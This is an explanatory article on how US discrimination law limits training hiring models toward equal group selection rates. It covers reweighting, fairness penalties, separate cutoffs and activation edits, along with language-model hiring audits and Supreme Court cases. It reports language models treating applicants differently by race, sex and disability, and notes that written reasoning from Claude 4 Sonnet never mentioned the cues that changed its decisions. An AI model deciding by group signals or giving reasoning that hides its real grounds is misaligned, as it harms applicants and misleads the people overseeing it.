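# Legal limits on training AI models toward group-level outcomes

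## What does it mean to train a model toward a group outcome, and why might the law object?

Employers, lenders and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. A model may select men far more often than women, or white applicants more often than Black ones. In response, its developer may change the training data, the training objective or the model's outputs to bring the selection rates closer together. An outcome-targeting intervention is a change like this, meant to bring a statistic about groups to a chosen value.

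Much discrimination law consists of process-based rules, which govern how a decision-maker treats each person, whatever the group totals turn out to be. Developers can therefore bring two groups' selection rates into line and still break the law by how they do it. In the Partnership on AI's *From Affirmative Action to Affirmative Algorithms*, Alice Xiang and Daniel Ho warned that many standard fairness methods use race or sex in an adjustment that resembles a point system, while the US Supreme Court has been moving toward treating any policy that takes account of race as discriminatory. They found it ironic that law against discrimination might stop developers from correcting biased models.

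Employers also take a legal risk if they do nothing about group outcomes. Liability under another part of US law can depend on group totals, so an employer can be liable for a model that nobody designed to disadvantage anyone.

### From training to a decision

To train a model, a developer gives it examples with the answers attached, and an optimization procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those answers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics, a vendor of hiring software, did this, and draws on four million job applications that went through pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The positive examples were the game results of at least 50 people who already held the job, and the negative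 examples were random profiles from the pymetrics database.

The finished model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. As pymetrics advised, the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as "recommend" and scores below it as "do not recommend". On average, 41.8 percent of applications scored below 0.5. With 2,404 applications for the average position, a low score usually meant that no human considered the application further.

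The games included no questions about race or sex. Both are protected characteristics, meaning the law restricts treating people differently because of them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. A model can produce different results for different races even if it never receives anyone's race, because other features may serve as proxies, meaning they carry information about a protected characteristic without naming it.

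### A hiring example

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer for 240 jobs. Group A has 600 applicants and group B has 400. The groups might be men and women, or two races. The employer scores everyone with a model and hires the top 240, of whom 180 belong to A and 60 to B. A's selection rate is 30 percent and B's is 15 percent.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest, so here it is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. Demographic parity is the target that both rates be equal:

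$$P(\text{selected} \mid A) = P(\text{selected} \mid B)$$

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists several other names for the same target, including statistical parity and equal acceptance rate. With 240 places for 1,000 people, parity means selecting 24 percent of each group.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Places that change hands |
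|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 180 (30%) | 60 (15%) | 0.50 | – |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 156 (26%) | 84 (21%) | 0.81 | 24 |
| Demographic parity | 144 (24%) | 96 (24%) | 1.00 | 36 |

The middle row comes from the four-fifths rule. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures with three other federal bodies. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). It takes at least 24 exchanges to reach four-fifths; 23 would leave the ratio at 0.79.

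The rule is a rough screen. A gap small enough to pass it can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, while a gap large enough to fail it may not count if the numbers are small or special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical. Bommasani and colleagues therefore pair the ratio with a standard test of whether chance could explain the gap, which treats a result of 1.96 or more as significant. The first model in the example scores about 5.4 on that test. After 24 exchanges, the score is about 1.8 and the impact ratio is 0.81, so the employer would pass both tests while still selecting A's applicants at a noticeably higher rate.

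The measured disparity also depends on which applicants are counted together. Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which would not concern a regulator. But when Bommasani and colleagues took each position separately, as US guidelines do, 10.62 percent of the positions they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. They also calculated that if Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the top group's rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded. Nobody loses a recommendation in that calculation, because a vendor can always recommend more people. When there are only 240 jobs, however, giving a job to someone in B means that someone in A doesn't get it.

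### Treatment, impact and who is bound

In law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Title VII, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (2008), makes it unlawful to refuse to hire "any individual" because of "such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The wording is about one person and the reason for one decision. An employer that turned away a qualified applicant for being a woman could not defend that decision by showing that it had hired many other women.

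Disparate impact is the other theory: a neutral practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The Supreme Court read it into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer had required a high school diploma or a passing test score that had little to do with the work and shut out Black applicants. Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991. A claim now runs in three steps, and the hiring example can go through all of them:

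1. Applicants from B must show that a particular practice, here the model, causes the disparity.
2. The employer must then show that selecting by the model's scores is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller gap, a less discriminatory alternative.

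So a ratio of 0.5 can start a disparate impact case but does not decide it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes disparate impact as "statistical parity by another name", which is an overstatement. An employer that wins at the second and third steps can lawfully keep a model that selects group A at twice group B's rate, and even the four-fifths rule does not require equal rates.

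The federal government is now withdrawing its support for this part of the law. In June 2026, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional on the ground that they push employers into race-based decisions. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines and projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Rescission would remove the four-fifths rule, which is part of the guidelines, but private plaintiffs could still bring the three-step claim because it is part of the statute, which only Congress can repeal.

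The legal limits also depend on whether the employer is public or private. Title VII binds both. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds only state and local governments, though the Supreme Court has found an equivalent duty on the federal government in the Fifth Amendment. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. The Constitution contains no disparate impact rule, however. The Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law is not invalid merely because it affects one race more than another. A city fire department that used the model in the example would have to satisfy both Title VII and the Constitution, while a private bank hiring tellers would face only Title VII. The Constitution can still affect the bank indirectly, since the Office of Legal Counsel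 argues that government may not pressure private employers into racial decisions it could not make itself.

### The applicant who loses a place

Now suppose the employer selects 144 people from A and 96 from B, instead of 180 and 60. The impact ratio rises from 0.5 to 1, and 36 people in A lose out. One of them is a woman who scored 0.64, above the original cutoff of 0.62, while a man in B who scored 0.58 is selected. Can she say that she lost the job because of her group membership?

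If the employer kept the first model but set a higher cutoff for A than for B, a rejected applicant from group A could plainly show that she lost the job because of her group, since she would have been hired with the same score in group B. A separate provision of Title VII, added by Congress in 1991, also bars employers from changing people's results on job tests, or setting "different cutoff scores" for them, on the basis of any characteristic that Title VII covers (U.S. Code, 2011). The employer can't answer her by pointing to the improved group statistic, because the statute protects her as an individual and she is worse off.

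Her case is harder if the employer drops one of the games for everybody, or trains a new model that never receives anyone's group when it scores them. All applicants then face the same model and the same cutoff. She can point out that the employer chose this model for its effect on the group totals, but she can't identify a moment when anyone considered her own group and lowered her score because of it. Computer scientists have a measure close to her question, called counterfactual fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected characteristic been different and everything causally prior to it stayed fixed. Applying the measure still leaves room for dispute, because someone must first decide which of her other traits would also have changed.

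Two old views of what discrimination law is for underlie the legal question. Anticlassification holds that the wrong is sorting individuals by race or sex at all, even for a benign purpose. Antisubordination holds that the wrong is keeping a group down, and that the law should attend to how groups fare. The 36 exchanges look like an injury on the first view, but possibly like a remedy on the second.

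### If the first model was wrong about group B

The example has so far assumed that the first model's scores are accurate, but they may not be. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and that tools built on data that underrepresent some workers can exclude qualified people. Burrows chaired the EEOC and defends disparate impact law, but the point about measurement does not depend on that position.

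Comparing error rates is one way to tell whether a model's results reflect a real difference between groups or create a false one. Equalized odds requires the model to select the same share of each group among people who would do the job well, and likewise among people who would not. Equal opportunity is looser and applies only to those who would do well. Two versions of the example follow, and both assume for simplicity that everyone selected is capable of the job.

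In the first version, 300 of the 600 people in A and 100 of the 400 in B could do the job well. The model selects 180 of the 300 and 60 of the 100, which is 60 percent of the capable people in each group. This satisfies equalized odds exactly, but the impact ratio is 0.5. To reach parity, the model would have to select 48 percent of the capable people in A and 96 percent of those in B. A displaced applicant could fairly complain that an equally capable person in the other group had twice the chance of being selected.

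In the second version, half of each group could do the job well, 300 people in A and 200 in B. The model still selects 180 people from A and 60 from B, which is now 60 percent of the capable people in A but only 30 percent of those in B. Parity brings both figures to 48 percent. The applicant from A who loses a place had it partly because the model failed to select people in B who were just as good. If the employer reached parity by collecting better examples or by testing for something closer to the work, she lost her place to people the first model had underrated, and it is much less obvious that she lost it because of her group.

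The selection rates are identical in the two versions, so the impact ratio is the same in both. To tell the versions apart, an employer would need to know how rejected applicants would have performed, but it normally sees only the people it hired. Bommasani and colleagues explain that an employer that used pymetrics shaped its model mainly by choosing which current employees served as positive examples. Those examples do not show how rejected applicants would have performed.

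Correcting a model can be illegal even when the model is proven wrong about a group. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city that promotes firefighters based on a written exam and a field test, each worth half. The city finds that the written exam predicts success well for white candidates and badly for nonwhite candidates, and that the field test does the reverse. Weighting the written exam at 75 percent for white candidates and 25 percent for nonwhite candidates would be more accurate. Title VII still forbids this, because the city would be scoring people differently by race and the 1991 provision has no exception for accuracy. It is a separate question whether a machine-learning model counts as an "employment related test" under that provision, and Bent observes that the lawmakers who banned race-adjusted test scores did not have such systems in mind.

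## How do training methods reach a group target, and what happens to individuals?

A developer who wants the hiring model to select 144 people from A and 96 from B, instead of 180 and 60, can change the training examples, the training objective or how the employer uses the finished scores. Each method uses group data at a different point, which affects what a rejected applicant can show. A useful test is whether her score or the decision changes when only the group on her record is changed.

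### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. Suppose the employer trains a new model on the 1,000 earlier applicants, with the 240 it hired as the positive examples. Group A supplied 75 percent of the hires but only 60 percent of the applicants, and a model trained on those records will tend to reproduce the difference. The developer therefore gives each example with group *g* and outcome *y* this weight:

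$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. For people from B who got the job, the weight is 0.4 × 0.24 / 0.06 = 1.6, so each counts as 1.6 people.

| Past applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 180 | 0.80 | 144 |
| A, not hired | 420 | 1.09 | 456 |
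| B, hired | 60 | 1.60 | 96 |
| B, not hired | 340 | 0.89 | 304 |

In the weighted data, 24 percent of each group got the job. A model trained on this data will usually come closer to parity on new applicants, but isn't guaranteed to reach it. Group data is used only to set the weights. The finished model doesn't receive an applicant's group, so changing the group on an application doesn't change the score.

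Developers can also relabel some of B's rejected applicants as hired. According to the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), reweighting can preserve more accuracy than relabeling, but it makes the process less transparent because it subtly changes the data's composition.

Reweighting can reach its target partly by making one group worse off. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 datasets in which a model had to find people with a medical condition. When the group with more true cases was also a minority, reweighting increased the share of that group's cases the model missed by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness, which was measured by how similar the two groups' miss rates were. Overall accuracy hardly changed,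 so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

The simulated records were accurate, as in the version of the hiring example where A really does contain more capable people. When records are inaccurate, the same weights can help. For instance, doctors may screen women from some minorities less often for postpartum depression, and Ionescu and colleagues note that reweighting might partly correct the resulting undercount.

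### Changing the objective

Ordinary training minimizes prediction error. A developer can add a penalty for the difference between the groups, which in a simple version looks like this:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(s_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\left|\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B\right|$$

Here ℓ measures how badly the score *s* predicts the outcome *y* for each person, and the last term is the gap between the two groups' average scores. The developer chooses λ. When λ is zero, training proceeds as usual, and at higher values the optimizer gives up more accuracy to shrink the gap.

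Training may penalize average scores even when the target is a gap in selection rates, because a selection rate changes only when somebody crosses the cutoff. Most small adjustments to the model don't change the rate, so the optimizer can't use it to find which adjustments would help. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) explains that developers therefore use a smoother substitute, such as the correlation between group and prediction. A model that does well on the substitute can still miss the selection-rate target.

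Adversarial training replaces the fixed penalty with a second model, which learns to predict each applicant's group from the hiring model's score. The developer trains the hiring model to predict outcomes well while making the second model predict badly:

$$L=L_{\text{outcome}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{group}}$$

If the score contains no information about group, any single cutoff will select both groups at the same rate. If the second model also receives the true outcome, the target becomes equalized odds. A weak second model can fail to detect group information that the score still contains, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is gone.

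Both methods need each person's group during training but don't use it afterward, so changing only the group on a new application again doesn't change the score. This doesn't settle whether the law treats using group data only in training as different treatment.

### Separate cutoffs

A developer can also leave the model as it is and give each group its own cutoff. In the hiring example, the employer might select people from A who score at least 0.66 and people from B who score at least 0.56. Changing the group on a record doesn't change the score, but it changes the decision for anyone who scores between 0.56 and 0.66, including the woman from A who scored 0.64.

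Separate cutoffs are the easiest of these methods to challenge in court, and they are also the most accurate way to reach a given pair of selection rates. Lipton and colleagues prove this in a few steps. Let *p* be the probability that a person would succeed, given everything in the data including group, and let *d* be 1 for people the employer selects and 0 for everyone else. Apart from a constant, accuracy depends only on

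$$\mathbb{E}\left[d\,(p-0.5)\right]$$

Once the employer has fixed how many people to take from each group, it maximizes this quantity by taking those with the highest *p* in each group, which means setting one cutoff per group. A model without access to group membership can at best make the same selections. If it takes the same number from each group but selects different people, it must pass over someone with a higher *p* for someone in the same group with a lower one.

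The proof assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities, which no employer does. It also defines accuracy as agreement with the recorded outcomes, which may be biased.

### Hair length and the order within a group

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, half of them women, to show how a model can reach a group target without taking anyone's sex as an input. Past employers had hired purely on work experience, which averaged 5 years for the women and 11 for the men. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. An ordinary model trained on this data selected applicants by experience and chose many more men than women.

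A model trained under a constraint that limited the link between sex and the prediction nearly equalized the hiring rates, with women hired at 105 percent of the men's rate. It did this by favoring applicants with long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience who would otherwise have been hired were rejected because their hair was short, while several long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

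Training had this result because the optimizer could reduce the gap only through features the model would receive. It can use any feature that differs between men and women, whether or not that feature is relevant to the job. An employer is unlikely to give a model hair length on purpose, but real applications contain many weaker proxies. Lipton and colleagues also point out that the method gives developers a reason to add features that reveal a person's group and predict nothing else.

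In the extreme case, the other features reveal group completely. If *z* is a person's group, *x* the rest of the application, and some calculation *g* recovers one from the other, then any rule that uses group has an exact copy that doesn't:

$$f(x,z)=f(x,g(x))$$

The copy makes the same decisions as a model with separate cutoffs for each group, but it would pass the test in which only the group on the record is changed. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less legally suspect than the model with separate cutoffs.

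They repeated the experiment with about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science at a large US university. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, students whose applications looked statistically female tended to gain from the constrained model, and those whose applications looked male tended to lose. The constrained model turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of 5 women, the group it was supposed to help.

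Women's admission rate rose from 71.4 to 77.6 percent of men's, the most the method could achieve. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3 percent with the same accuracy, and close to 100 percent by giving up less than one additional point of accuracy. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the constrained model in effect favored applicants in subfields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. A woman who wanted to study machine learning could lose her place this way, and neither checking the group totals nor changing the sex on her record would reveal it.

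However, reordering people within a group is sometimes right, and Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) work out when in *Reranking individuals*. Suppose a model underrates every woman by 10 percent compared with a man of the same education. The women are still in the correct order, so setting their cutoff at 90 percent of the men's corrects the error completely, and reordering them can only do harm. But if a model marks down career breaks, it would underrate mothers compared with other women. No single cutoff for women can fix that, so a developer would have to change their order.

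Developers who compare debiasing methods only by their group statistics can miss how the methods affect individuals. On one standard income dataset, Goethals and colleagues found that one method gave a positive decision to 0.5 percent of people and another to 39.3 percent, when the true figure was 23.9 percent. Neither method would be much use to an employer with 240 jobs to fill. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compared debiasing methods and found marked differences in how many people each one affected and who they were. The choice of method therefore affects who loses a place, even if the developer looks only at the totals.

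### Methods for language models

Employers increasingly use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to assess résumés. The model usually receives the applicant's name, pronouns and memberships along with the work history, unless someone removes them. These details give it information about the applicant's group when it decides, so changing a name can change the result.

Developers build these models in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and answer the way the developer wants. A developer can intervene during post-training or later, when the model is in use.

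**Balanced fine-tuning data.** In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on example answers. To reduce bias, the developer can include each résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and attach the same answer to both. The developer uses group data when building these pairs. The model still receives the name as input, so changing the name on a new résumé can change the answer, although the training should make that less likely.

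**Preference training.** Here people, or another model, compare two answers and mark the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, commonly by fitting

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

where *r* is the reward. The developer then trains the language model toward answers with high rewards. Group data can enter through the raters' instructions or through their own leanings, without anyone writing down a target. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a way to study this. Its experimenters take 400 preference pairs from 200 hiring cases, each with a male and a female version, and alter a chosen share of the labels so that they favor the stereotypical recommendation. When the share reaches one, every label does. Developers use the same kind of training to adjust a chatbot's political balance.

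The employer can tell the model in the prompt to ignore race and sex, which requires no group data or training. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues found that such instructions worked well on short invented scenarios, such as a one-paragraph description of a job candidate.

**Edits to internal activations.** As a language model reads a résumé, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction in those numbers that tracks race or sex and then neutralize it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, average the activations for prompts about each of two groups, take the difference between the averages, and rescale it into a direction *u* of length one. They then find the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction, and shift every activation *v* to it:

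$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

If prompts about white applicants average 3 along the race direction and prompts about Black applicants average 1, the researchers set the value for every résumé to 2. They do this for both race and sex, at every layer of the model and for every word or word fragment of the input. They need group labels to find the directions but not to make the change, which is the same for every applicant. If it works, changing only the applicant's name should hardly affect the answer.

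An edit can change a model's output without removing the underlying information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a common technique that adds a direction to the activations of Llama-2-7B, an older open model. The technique switched the model's gendered word choice in 92.6 percent of cases, but a separate classifier could still recover the original gender 99.3 percent of the time, more often than before the edit. The paper's proposed method lowered the recovery rate to 63.3 percent, but it also reduced accuracy in identifying the person's profession by 6.7 points.

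### Realistic hiring prompts

Audits of language models usually give a model the same résumé under different names and compare how often it selects each version. Because the qualifications are identical, a gap shows that the name or another signal of group changed some answers. The impact ratio instead compares selection rates among real applicants, so a model with no gap in such an audit could still select men at twice the rate of women if their résumés differ in other ways.

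Karvonen and Marks suspected that earlier audits had been too simple. They began with two existing tests, one of which used real information technology résumés, and tried four instructions against bias. The instructions worked in this simple setting. The racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, stayed under 2 percentage points in each of four open models.

They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page and the same instructions against bias, the gap in the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

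The gap disappeared when the prompt required the commercial models to write out their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the gap. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, 63 résumés got a different decision when the signal of race or sex changed, and the reasoning never mentioned either one in those cases.

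To check whether Meta's own language about diversity was responsible, the researchers removed phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", but the gap remained about as large. Even when the résumés were anonymous but listed an alumni network, open models favored members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over members from Georgetown and Emory.

Editing the activations worked much better than instructions. It reduced the gaps in the open models, including those that came from college affiliation, to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. Where there was already little bias, the share of applicants that a model accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. But the method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model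 can't apply it. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, so even these tests only partly resembled real screening.

### Which way do the models lean?

Most audits since then have found gaps in the same direction, though their size varies considerably. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for distinctively Black or white names, and asked whether to call the candidate back. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points. A large field experiment with human employers found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

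Of the 13 later models, nine favored applicants with Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. In a similar comparison by sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, asked models to choose between two candidates with different qualifications and told them each candidate's sex, race and disability status. They ran 70,800 comparisons per model across 177 occupations. The 20 post-trained models chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, but they chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often than non-disabled ones.

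Models also favored women in two smaller sets of tests. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) examined six models on three tasks and detected 22 biases by sex, all in favor of women, and 21 by race or ethnicity, all in favor of minorities. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese prompts and Japanese-style résumés and found that five models favored women even when told to disregard name and gender.

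The result can reverse when the model answers a different question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. Each model answered both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got the higher average estimate, by between 0.98 and 2.82 percent.

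Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female ones used words like "empathetic", as real résumés and references often do. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. An employer that used a model both to pick candidates and to set their pay could conceivably favor women in the first task and men in the second.

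The order in which candidates appear can affect a model's choice more than their demographics do. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), all six models tended to favor marginalized groups in hiring, but they also tended to favor whichever candidate came first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the effect of position was 0.80 and the effect of demographics was 0.11 on the same scale. Auditors who don't swap the order could easily mistake one effect for the other.

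### Did fairness training cause the preference?

A popular explanation is that developers overcorrected when they trained their models to avoid discriminating against women and minorities. The reversal after 2023 fits this explanation, but Gao and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. Their comparison across years relies on a single early model, and much else about training changed over the same period. *Biases in the Blind Spot* also treats overcorrection as a hypothesis, and says that one clean test would be to compare a base model with its post-trained version.

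Wang and colleagues made that comparison for ten pairs of models. They found that post-training increased the advantage for women from roughly 3 percent to 13 percent, and the advantage for Black candidates from roughly 2 percent to 10 percent. This is good evidence that something in post-training strengthens the preference.

This result is weaker evidence about fairness training in particular. The base models chose almost at random, so they hardly responded to qualifications, sex or race. Post-training increased the weight on each qualification by 235 to 352 percent and the weight on sex and race by about 400 percent. Much of the growth in the demographic effects could therefore have come from the models learning to do the task.

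*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared another ten pairs and found much smaller changes. The researchers signaled race and sex through names and age through graduation dates, and ran 121,600 trials on each model. After post-training, models were 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to call back Black and female applicants. The change for race disappeared when the researchers left out two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. In both, post-training had nearly removed a penalty of about 7 points against Black applicants, which looks more like a correction than an overshoot. Leaving out one other model cut the change for sex to half a point.

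The two studies' results may differ because one states race and sex outright and the other only implies them through names. A model trained on many examples about discrimination might well respond more strongly to an explicit label, though neither study tests this. Bone and colleagues found a more consistent change for age. Post-trained models were 3.6 points less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift was negative in eight of the ten pairs. Presumably no developer wanted this, so post-training can evidently produce an unintended preference.

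*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) measured how readily a model assumed that a worker was a woman after each of three successive post-training stages. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on examples, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. That final stage usually covers subjects like mathematics and code, so it is an unlikely place for fairness training. The model's task was not a hiring decision.

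Wang and colleagues examined the published training data of one model family, Olmo 3. Among 110,295 examples about safety, the share arguing for equal standing was 34 percent lower for disability than for gender and 40 percent lower than for race. Disabled candidates also fared worst in the hiring tests, but the other two groups don't fit the pattern, because race had the largest share of such examples while women had a larger advantage in hiring than Black candidates did. Comparing three groups in one family's training data can't establish a cause. To isolate the effect of fairness training, a developer would have to post-train the same base model with and without the examples about discrimination, then run the same hiring audit on both versions.

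## What have US courts forbidden even when the overall result looks fair?

With cutoffs of 0.66 for A and 0.56 for B, the employer in the hiring example selects both groups at about the same rate, and the woman from A who scored 0.64 loses her place. Six Supreme Court decisions between 1978 and 2025 bear on whether she has a case despite the equal rates. Five apply Title VII to public employers, but the statute also binds private ones. The sixth, on university admissions, applies the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. None concerned machine learning, so a court would have to reason by analogy from pension plans, written exams and admissions files.

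### A true generalization about women

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid the same monthly pension to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Because women live longer on average, the average woman's pension cost more, so the department made women contribute 14.84 percent more than comparable men. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but held that the department had still violated Title VII.

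The Court reasoned that the statute protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, and those women had taken home less pay without getting anything extra in retirement. The Court wrote that even "a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disadvantage someone it does not fit.

The department replied that women as a group lost nothing, since they would draw their pensions for longer. The Court said this might defeat a disparate impact claim, but it was no defense to a policy that openly charged each woman more because of her sex. The department also argued that equal contributions would force men to subsidize women. The Court answered that insurance always involves subsidies, such as from healthy people to sick ones, and that Congress had already decided against classifying workers by sex when it passed Title VII, which has no exception for group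 differences in cost.

Chief Justice Burger, joined by one other justice, dissented on this point. He argued that an employer can check whether a particular woman is strong enough for a job, but can't check in advance how long she will live. When the individual fact can't be known, in his view, an employer that relies on sound group statistics comes as close as anyone can to treating people as individuals. His argument matters for machine learning because a developer can't observe an applicant's future performance either and must estimate it from other people's records. The majority, however, said that employers may not use the forbidden classifications to predict individual risks or individual performance.

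In one version of the hiring example, half of group A could do the job well but only a quarter of group B could. A model that received each applicant's group might become more accurate by lowering the scores of B's applicants. *Manhart* rules out that use of group membership even if the statistic is correct. It also weakens the defense that separate cutoffs are more accurate. Lipton and colleagues proved that separate cutoffs are the most accurate way to reach a given pair of selection rates, but their proof relies on estimates of each person's chance of success that take group into account.

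The Court asked whether the employer would have treated a person differently "but for that person's sex". This is close to the test of changing only the group on an applicant's record and seeing whether the decision changes. Separate cutoffs fail that test for the woman who scored 0.64.

The Court suggested that its ruling would still allow an employer to set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market. Burger pointed out that insurers there were free to use the same mortality tables. The Court also refused to order refunds, partly because pension administrators could reasonably have thought that plans like the one it struck down were lawful.

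### A balanced list of promotions

The department in *Manhart* openly treated women differently, whereas *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a written exam that was the same for all candidates. A Connecticut welfare agency required employees to pass it to become permanent supervisors. Black candidates scored 6.7 points lower than white candidates on average, and the state set a low passing score for everyone, apparently to reduce the exam's racial impact. Even so, only 26 of 48 Black candidates passed (54.2 percent), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (79.5 percent), for an impact ratio of 0.68, well below four-fifths.

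Four Black employees who had already worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years failed the exam and sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates who had passed. They made up 22.9 percent of the original Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the white ones. The state argued that this result was a complete defense because it had promoted Black candidates at about 1.7 times the white rate.

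The Court disagreed, five votes to four. Title VII forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that deprive "any individual of employment opportunities", and the four employees had lost the opportunity to compete for promotion. Promoting other Black candidates did not restore that opportunity. The Court held that the state had to show that the exam was related to the job, whatever the final promotion totals, but it did not hold that the exam was unlawful.

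Justice Powell's dissent makes a strong logical objection. The four employees could bring a disparate impact claim only because of how their group had performed at the first stage, so, he argued, they could not stop the state from answering with group figures from the last. He also warned that public employers with little money might abandon testing and adopt quotas. The majority's position is easier to defend if the injury is the unjustified barrier itself and the group figures only identify which barriers an employer must justify.

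In a version of the hiring example, an employer uses the model to pick 480 finalists, then interviews them and corrects the model's results by choosing enough people from B to reach demographic parity.

| | A | B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | – |
| Pass the model's screen | 360 (60%) | 120 (30%) | 0.50 |
| Hired, as a share of applicants | 144 (24%) | 96 (24%) | 1.00 |
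| Hired, as a share of finalists | 40% | 80% | 0.50 |

Under *Teal*, the 280 people in B whom the model screened out can still require the employer to show that its scores are job-related. Finalists from A who lost out because of their group have a disparate treatment claim. The employer therefore has potential plaintiffs in both groups, even though it hires from them at equal rates. This use of a model is realistic and resembles how employers used pymetrics scores.

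If the employer instead hires directly from the model's scores, with a separate cutoff for each group, applicants from B have no earlier screen to challenge. *Teal* still weakens the employer's defense against applicants from A, because the Court refused to excuse an injury to some people on the ground that others were treated well.

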